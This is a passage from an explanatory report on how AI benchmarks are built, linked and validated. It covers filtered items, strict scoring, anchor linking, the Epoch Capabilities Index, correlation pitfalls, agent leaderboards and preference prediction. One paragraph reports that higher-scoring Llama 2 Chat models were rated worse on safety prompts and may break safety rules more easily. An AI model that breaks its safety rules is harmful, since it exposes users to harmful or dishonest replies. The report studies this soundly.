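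The penalty is smaller when answers vary between attempts. If A had an 80% chance of solving each item in the pool, its failures would be random and it would score 80% on a second attempt. Real models fall between these extremes because they fail some items consistently and others only occasionally.

C's result also suggests why a filtered test may not stay hard for long. An item that exposes a peculiarity of one model may be easy for the next model. Shirali and colleagues cite evidence that filtered collections can saturate faster than ordinary ones.

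Using a panel of several models spreads the penalty among them, though not always evenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Two models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. For close variants of the questions, the panel grew to seven, with three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

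OpenAI's models then took first, second and fourth place out of 18. The composition of the panel could have helped them, but they may also be the best at these tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. Kelly and colleagues point out that they collected the items before 16 of the 18 tested models came out. This rules out direct selection against those models, but not against weaknesses they share with their predecessors. One could check for this by ranking each developer's models only on items that other developers' models had failed, and seeing whether the order changes.

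Organisers can avoid much of this problem by choosing items according to whether people can solve them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, argues that a test of human-level perception should establish what people can solve without regard to how models perform. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task for the second edition of ARC-AGI, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two people solved. Items chosen this way may still be too easy for models.

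### Easy items with stricter scoring

Humanity's First Exam makes a test harder mainly by changing the scoring. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, but its items are meant to be easy for people. One item shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

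The test has 136 families of four questions, an original and three variants with different names, layouts or details. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which estimates the chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16. One wrong answer among the 24 therefore reduces the family's score from 100% to 33%.

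The last column of this table shows what the strict score would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success:

| Model | Single attempts right | All 16 right | All 16 right if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
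| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models scored much higher than the figures in the last column because their failures cluster on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in the strict score to questions a model failed all six times, and the rest to questions it sometimes solved.

Some of the apparent inconsistency between variants probably comes from differences in difficulty. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three combined. Reviewers had checked that the four questions followed the same logic, but shared logic doesn't make them equally hard to see or understand.

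Stricter scoring separates the leading models better, but the improvement is smaller than it looks from the raw gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Because the error margins also grow, the gap rises only from about 4.3 to 6.6 standard errors, if the two models' scores are treated as independent.

The strict scores also need a human comparison, which the study does not provide. Four people each tried the original question in every family once, and they correctly answered 90.8% of those in the final test. If a person's mistakes were independent and the variants equally hard, that person would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time. The best models may therefore be more reliable than people on this test, even though its items were chosen because some models failed them.

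People and models also do badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

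### Linking two editions with anchor items

Whatever method organisers use to make a test harder, they need a way to compare its scores with those from the old edition. Zero on an ability scale usually represents the average ability of the models used to calibrate the test. If organisers calibrate the new edition on better models, zero represents a higher ability than it did on the old scale.

Anchor items, which appear in both editions, reveal the size of the shift. Here is an example with five of them:

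| Anchor item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The anchor items have not changed, so the organisers add 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. A model with a new ability of 1.2 has an ability of 1.7 on the old scale. Its predicted chance of solving an average anchor item remains 83%, because the gap between ability and difficulty is 1.6 on both scales. The organisers can then calculate the model's expected score on the old edition without running the model on it.

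This correction assumes that a unit of ability is the same size on both scales. If the differences grew steadily from the easiest anchor to the hardest, the organisers would also have to stretch or shrink the new scale. The anchors should also resemble the rest of the test. If they were all algebra problems, the correction would be poor for a test that also contains geometry.

Leaked anchors inflate the scores of new models. Suppose the newer models have seen all five items in training, and the items' average difficulty on the new scale is −1.0 instead of −0.4. The organisers would add 1.1 instead of 0.5. The model above would get an ability of 2.3 instead of 1.7, and its predicted chance of solving an item with an old difficulty of 1.0 would rise from 67% to 79%. This happens even if every other item in the new edition is fresh, and it affects all models tested on that edition, including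 any that never saw the anchors.

If only one anchor has leaked, its difference will stand out from the others and the organisers can drop it. But if all of them have leaked to a similar extent, the differences still match and the organisers can't detect the error. There is therefore a trade-off between freshness and comparability. Replacing every item protects best against leaks but leaves nothing to link the editions, while every reuse of an anchor gives developers another chance to obtain it. Organisers can slow the exposure, though not end it, by keeping a large secret set of anchors and using only some of them each time.

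Language models allow another kind of link because a saved model, unlike a pupil, does not change between editions. Organisers can run the same old models on both editions, so every item in the new one can be fresh. If these models average 0.8 on the old scale and 0.3 on the new one, the correction is again 0.5. However, if the models had already seen items from the old edition, their abilities on the old scale will be overestimated and the correction will again be too large.

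Organisers also need continued access to the old models. This is easiest with models whose weights are public, because companies withdraw hosted ones. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results in Humanity's First Exam because Google retired the model during the work and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Old models do little to link two editions if they fail nearly every item on the new one. Both methods also assume that the two editions measure the same ability, which is doubtful for ARC-AGI. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored similarly on the second edition (92.5% and 90.4%), but scored 7.8% and 30.2% on the third in July 2026.

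### Joining many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses shared models to link whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI described in mid-2026. It gives every model a single number, even if the model has taken only some of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark roughly as the theory treats an item:

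expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the available scores. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range of capability.

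Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and a is 1 for both. Its capability is then 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above the old model. Its expected score on the easy benchmark is 98%, so there is little reason to run the easy benchmark.

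The units are arbitrary here too. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, a value of 150, according to the LessWrong post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% better in any practical sense than one that scores 130.

The index is useful for tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate, but it assumes that each benchmark's difficulty stays the same over time. Leaks and tuning break this assumption, because newer models then score higher on an old benchmark than their general capability would predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations in progress, but a leak that affected many benchmarks at once could look like an acceleration.

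Scores also need to come from comparable harnesses, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, lists like-for-like scores among the things still to be built. Differences between harnesses matter especially at very high scores. With a = 1, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness would put it 0.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% with the adapter would put it 6.9 units above. Results from other benchmarks would reduce such an error, but less for a model with few results. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says coverage is patchier for smaller models because Epoch mostly tests leading ones.

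The LessWrong post objects mainly to the single scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty fits both groups. The post tries a version with four separate skills, and notes that Epoch's own analysis also found more than one dimension in scores from models alone. One number can still summarise models well if their skills tend to rise together, but it will mislead a user who mainly needs a skill that a generally strong model is weak in.

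A high score on the index also does not show that a model is good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

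## What would show that a benchmark predicts an outcome?

Few benchmarks come with evidence that their scores predict later results outside the test, a property called predictive validity. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined what their benchmark measures, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

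*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analysed 28 cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark results often disappointed in use. These cases show that a system can score well and still disappoint, but they can't show how common this is, because nobody has counted the systems with equally good scores that worked well.

### Designing the study

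A good study starts with the decision the score is meant to inform. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. All used scores to compare models. Academic researchers generally accepted a higher score as progress, while people working on products or policy wanted more evidence before acting. A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it released. One software developer had seen colleagues make minor code changes because of a benchmark, but had never seen a benchmark determine a launch decision.

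Caution about high scores can be sensible. Suppose 60 models score below a company's cutoff and 57 of them are inadequate for the job, while only 20 of the 40 models above the cutoff are adequate. A low score then correctly predicts inadequacy 95% of the time, but a high score correctly predicts adequacy only half the time. Readers would miss this difference if a study reported only overall accuracy.

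The outcome has to come from outside the test. For a coding model, it could be how long developers take to finish their tasks, which researchers have measured in trials. The outcome should also be scored differently from the test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, those with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format had a stronger effect than measuring the same concept. If a language model grades both the test and the outcome, some of the agreement may come from the grading.

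Researchers should also choose the benchmark, the harness and the scoring formula before they see any outcomes. With ten models, a benchmark unrelated to the outcome has a 2.5% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.65. A researcher who tries 20 such benchmarks and reports the best has about a 40% chance of reporting a correlation at least that high.

The last step is to check the forecast on models or workplaces that played no part in producing it.

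### Rank correlation and the level of the outcome

Rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same models agree. The usual version, Spearman's, uses the difference between each model's two ranks. In this invented example, users accept or reject the work of five models:

| Model | Benchmark score | Work accepted | Rank on benchmark | Rank at work | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
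| A | 90% | 36% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 85% | 41% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 30% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 75% | 19% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 70% | 24% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The benchmark puts eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order. But five models have only 120 possible orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random order would do this well 6.7% of the time.

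The average benchmark score is 80%, but users accept only 30% of the models' work. Rank correlation does not measure this gap, and would still be 0.8 if users accepted half as much work from every model.

A researcher can forecast the share of a model's work that users will accept by fitting a straight line to the five results. For a sixth model that scores 88% on the benchmark, the line predicts 37%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 60%. A company that needs at least 30% would still not know whether the model is good enough. To support a decision like this, a study has to report the size of its forecast errors, in percentage points of accepted work, as well as the correlation.

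### Why a correlation can be too low or too high

Noise in either measure weakens a correlation. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent repetitions of it, so a reliability of 1 means no noise. For ordinary correlations, and roughly for rank correlations,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome).

If the true correlation between a benchmark and an outcome is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.48, or 0.55. Dividing by √0.48 recovers 0.8, but that correlation applies only to a benchmark without noise, which nobody has. Buyers have to choose using noisy scores, so it is fairer to correct only for noise in the outcome. Dividing by √0.6 does this and gives about 0.72.

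Comparing only the best models also lowers the correlation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points among all models but only 5 points among the leading ones. If the same straight line relates scores to outcomes in both groups, with equal spread around it, a correlation of 0.8 among all models falls to about 0.41 among the leaders. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) found that pairs of benchmarks often agree well over a wide range of models but poorly on the top few. Both correlations are correct, but the lower one is relevant to someone choosing between the leading models.

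A small group of models also makes the estimate imprecise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) calculates that with 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The paper cites advice to use at least ten models.

Benchmark scores and real-world outcomes can be highly correlated just because both rise over time. Suppose ten models are released at regular intervals. On average, each scores 3 points higher than the one before, and the share of its work that users accept is 2 points higher because the surrounding tools keep improving. Around these trends, scores and acceptance rates vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 points. The correlation between them is about 0.9, but the score doesn't help in choosing between two models released on the same day. The release date would predict acceptance just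 as well, so a study should check whether adding the score improves on a forecast from the date alone.

Models from one family are not independent cases, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a study has 20 models from four families, and the members of each family behave almost identically. The study effectively has four independent cases, so the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.58 instead of 0.23. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their error margins. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) chose its 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies, but less similar models from the same family can remain.

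### Forecasting an unseen family

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) took several of these precautions. They used 23 models from six families to test whether four well-known common-sense benchmarks predict results on eight small tests of skills such as recognising sarcasm. They fitted a formula to five families, used it to forecast the sixth family's results, and repeated this with each family left out in turn. They also checked whether the common-sense scores improved on a forecast based on model size and three unrelated tests. The outcomes were also test results, so the study is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about real work.

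R² measures how accurate the forecasts were. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. On a test of whether a model can follow a character's mistaken beliefs, adding the common-sense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48. Accuracy on the sarcasm test correlated with several of the benchmarks, but every forecast for unseen families had a negative R², a failure that the correlations alone would not have shown.

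Cleaned-up or reworded versions of the four benchmarks predicted the outcomes no better than the originals. Repairing a test's items may therefore do little to improve its predictive validity, but noise in the outcomes could have hidden an improvement, and one of the eight tests had only 31 items.

### The competition with 149 teams

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that leaderboards should rank AI agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions. Their most direct evidence is a 2025 competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. It attracted 149 teams, but only 24 named teams had a public score above zero.

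Every team used the same language model, so the competition compared the teams' prompts and code. In the planning track, teams improved the way the agent divides a job into steps. In the execution track, they improved the way it carries those steps out. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden ones with new types of equipment:

| Track | Teams | Rank correlation, public and hidden | 95% interval | Average public score | Average hidden score |
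| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.87 | 54.0% | 42.7% |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 | 54.6% | 53.2% |

In planning, much of the teams' ranking carried over, but the average score fell by 11 points. Part of that fall may come from choosing each team's best public entry. The ranking did not carry over in execution, although the average score hardly changed.

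*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, the organisers' analysis (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), concludes that public execution scores provide no information about hidden performance. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* more cautiously calls the result "suggestive only".

The tests were also very short. One scenario is worth 9 points, and at a score of 55% the standard error is up to 15 points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, a difference of three scenarios. Suppose the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points and luck added noise with a standard deviation of 15. Each test would then have a reliability of 10²/(10² + 15²), or 0.31, and even if ability carried over perfectly, the expected correlation between scores would be only about 0.31. With 13 teams,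 a correlation of −0.13 would not be surprising.

The competition also shows why organisers should test a scoring formula before using it. One component was supposed to count for 10% of a team's score in each track, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. When the organisers tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

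### Three tests of transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three ways to check whether a ranking of agents carries over:

1. **Held-out scenarios.** Split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in both parts, and compare the rankings. This is the easiest test, so passing it means little.
2. **A new subset.** Rank the agents on all types of equipment except one, test them on that one, and repeat for each type. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a ranking on chillers holds for hydraulic pumps.
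3. **Altered wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, without changing the task, and see whether the agents do equally well.

In the paper, a rank correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests counts as support for the claim that rankings do not transfer reliably. The paper also sets other conditions, including one on how often the top three agents drop out of the top five.

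The 0.85 threshold does not account for noise. If both rankings have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.8 even if ability transferred perfectly, and this would count as instability under the paper's threshold. Researchers could correct for this by running the original test twice on different scenarios of the same kind. If the two runs correlate at 0.8 and the ranking on new equipment also correlates at 0.8 with the original, the change of equipment probably did not make the ranking less stable.

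The paper also proposes a single score for ranking agents:

α × (average score) − β × (variation in rank across the three tests) − γ × (spread of scores between scenarios).

The paper does not give final values for the weights α, β and γ, and nobody has tested whether the score predicts anything better than the plain average does. The last term, a penalty for spread, could also change sharply with a small difference in pass rate. The paper measures spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter of the way from the bottom and from the top. If scenarios are simply pass or fail, an agent that passes 74% of them has a range of 1 and receives the full penalty, while one that passes 76% has a range of 0 and receives none.

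All three tests use only benchmark results. They can show that a ranking holds for new equipment or new wording, but the equipment's operators care about outcomes such as fewer breakdowns and false alarms. The paper acknowledges that it has no data linking its rankings to such outcomes, or to how often operators overrule an agent.

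## Do scores predict results on other tests and users' preferences?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a handful of scores can predict many of the rest to within several points. These predictions are much less useful for choosing between two models of similar strength. The evidence that benchmarks predict users' preferences is weaker, because it comes from very few models or from simulated preferences.

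### Why scores rise and fall together

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found a positive correlation between every pair. Such a pattern can be summarised with a common factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. The common factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five of these benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models found an average correlation of 0.81 between the benchmarks and the common factor, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Squaring that correlation gives the 66% of variance mentioned earlier.

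A common factor can reflect something other than a single underlying ability. Suppose someone tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump. Older children do better at all three, so the results rise together and the common factor mostly reflects age. That factor would help little in finding the best jumper in a class of ten-year-olds. Size seems to play a similar role for language models. *Quantifying construct validity* reviews an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest of three factors had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size.

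Even with a strong common factor, two models with the same general ability can score very differently on a single test. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points and the factor accounts for 75% of the variance. The part of the scores that the factor doesn't explain then has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. The gap between two models with the same general ability has a standard deviation of about 11 points, some of which is noise.

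### Filling in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used these correlations to predict scores that nobody has measured. They collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the possible combinations. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, their method, BenchPress, places models that took different tests in one system, but it gives each model more than one number. It works as follows:

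1. Convert each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
2. Express each converted score as a number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average.
3. Take the model's average position on the benchmarks it has taken as the first forecast for the others.
4. Correct the forecast for the model's pattern of strengths, using two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark.
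5. Convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose a model scores, on average, one standard deviation above the others, and the converted scores on a mathematics benchmark have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The first forecast is 1.4, which converts back to 80%. If the model is better at coding than at mathematics, the correction might be −0.3, which lowers the forecast to 1.1, or 75%.

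Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, had an error of 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden and 3.5 points when they were included. It may have memorized some of the published results.

Predicting a new model's scores is harder. For 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, BenchPress learned only from models that were already out. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures exaggerate the improvement because the calculation counts each known score as a forecast with no error. Models in the collection have 31 scores on average. When ten of 31 are known, the reported median is the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors instead of the eleventh, so the typical error on a benchmark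 without a known score is larger than 2.57 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) can predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That median includes the known scores, counted as perfect forecasts. They also chose the five benchmarks using the same data on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the set as a permanent recommendation.

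An error of 4 or 5 points is small compared with the range from the weakest to the strongest model, but large compared with the gaps between leading models. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of all pairs of models correctly, and 92.1% of the pairs whose true scores differed by at least 5 points, which made up about 77% of the total. These two accuracy figures are medians across benchmarks. If they applied to all the pairs together, BenchPress would have ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

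Most of the original scores come from developers' own materials, and the forecasts, like shortened tests, reproduce any inflation in them. An evaluator could use BenchPress to decide which tests are worth running, but a forecast can't reveal a leak or an unexpected weakness in a new model.

### Where rankings disagree

Agent benchmarks often disagree about which systems are best. Patel and colleagues cite Exgentic, an analysis by Bandel and colleagues (2026) in which rank correlations between six varied agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of task and do not generalise well. The range alone is weak evidence for this, because six benchmarks form 15 pairs, and if each ranking covered only ten agents, chance could spread the correlations at least that widely even if the true correlation were 0.6 for every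 pair.

Similarity between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks that involve images, ranked models somewhat differently from three general tests, with rank correlations of 0.67 for MMMU-Pro, 0.59 for GPQA Diamond and 0.44 for ChartQA-Pro. Its spatial-planning tasks agreed much better with SpatialWorld, an interactive test of physical tasks, with a correlation of 0.895. That comparison included only 12 models, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.97, so the difference from the ChartQA-Pro correlation is more convincing than the difference from the MMMU-Pro one.

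Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that removing every other benchmark in the target's category, such as mathematics, did not measurably worsen their forecasts, whereas removing the individual benchmarks that correlated most closely with the target did. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to conflict with it, because a broad category is a poor guide to which tests agree, and two tests in different categories may require a model to do much the same work.

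### Unequal practice

Rankings can also disagree because developers prepare their models for different kinds of tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this practice from training on the test's own items. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of this training than others.

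Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. For the same amount of computation in the original training, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k. The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training (fine-tuning) on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8k, all from sources other than the tests themselves. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was about half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

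A second experiment helps to separate the effect of practice from that of leaked items. ARC and HellaSwag have four possible answers per question, but evaluators usually show the model only the question and compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer as a continuation. In this format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Because the questions were the same in both formats, the newer models probably led because they were better at multiple choice, not because they had memorised the questions.

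Practice of this kind can change how model families compare. Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Pythia, whose models did no better than guessing on the two original tests. After the same fine-tuning, the scores of Qwen 1.5, Pythia and Llama 2 all rose with training computation in much the same way.

The newer models may still have had a real advantage. Two models can score the same after the same training even though one was already better at the task, and therefore more useful, beforehand. Practice on word problems is useful if people will ask the model word problems, but practice at choosing among four listed answers is less useful because users rarely supply the options.

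### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then ran each one on that benchmark's test questions.

After the models had equal practice, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had disagreed a good deal before the equal practice, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 afterwards.

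Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning does not create this agreement by making the models more alike. They measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (tau 0.78). The agreement was weaker for models that had already been trained to follow instructions (0.51).

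Much of the added agreement between benchmarks after fine-tuning may still reflect model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their common factor after fine-tuning rose with the computation used in training. A 14-billion-parameter model will beat a tiny one on almost any test once both have been fine-tuned for it. Zhang and colleagues probably also increased the agreement by leaving out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

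The procedure measures a model's potential, which may differ from the performance a user receives. In this invented example, the order depends on what the buyer plans to do:

| Model | Score as released | Score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 86% |
| B | 78% | 82% |

A hospital that will fine-tune a model on its own records should look at the second column and start with A. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is better served by B, which performs better as released. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for people who will adapt a model, and ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. The method can't always be used, because some commercial models can't be fine-tuned and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

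### Do benchmarks predict what people prefer?

In a study at Meta, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's judgements of four Llama 2 Chat models (*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*). They ran the models on 160 benchmarks and subtests, and paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with GPT-3.5's on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7.

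Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. But models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings on safety prompts and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety tests may be poor. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were only weakly related to most benchmarks.

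There were many judgements but only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Any two measures that improve with size will therefore correlate across these models. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so if all 160 benchmarks were unrelated to the ratings and to each other, about seven would still match the human ranking perfectly by chance.

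Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast each model's ratings from the other three models, using about 150 benchmark scores. Most forecasts were close to the real ratings, but model size alone might have predicted them just as well. The researchers warn that the result may not extend to other models.

### Reweighting questions to match preferences

Some questions may predict preferences well even if a plain average of all the questions predicts them badly. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave each question its own weight and adjusted the weights until the total score ranked models in the preferred order.

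Suppose users prefer model A to model B. Both solve question 1, only A solves question 2 and only B solves question 3, so their plain scores are equal. Raising the weight of question 2 and lowering that of question 3 puts A ahead. For each pair, the program tries to reduce the penalty

ln(1 + exp(−(score of preferred model − score of other model))).

The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred model leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

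Gutierrez and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to about 21,000 questions. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The preferences did not come from people who had compared these models. They came from reward models, programs that have learned from earlier human or GPT-4 judgements to score a reply. The table shows rank correlations with the preferences of two reward models for helpfulness:

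| Models tested | Reward model | Plain score | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 13 billion parameters | ArmoRM | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Over 30 billion | ArmoRM | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Over 70 billion | ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Over 13 billion | GPT2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Over 30 billion | GPT2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Over 70 billion | GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

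Reweighting was a large improvement for ArmoRM at every size, but for GPT2 and the largest models, it did no better than the single most relevant of 52 tasks. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that already has some positive correlation with the preferences.

The tested models were new to the method and larger than the ones it had learned from, but they came from the same leaderboard, and some were probably bigger versions of models in the training group. The weights could work less well for a new model family with different strengths. The method also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when nobody knows which ones are informative. Groups of about 20 models sometimes worked as well, but the researchers found these groups by trying many and checking the results. They could not find a way to use model family or generation to pick a good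 group in advance.

Both reward models are supposed to represent helpfulness, but for language models over 30 billion parameters, the plain score has a correlation of 0.33 with one and 0.05 with the other. A company using this method would therefore first have to decide which definition of helpfulness to aim for.

### Why preference is an imperfect outcome

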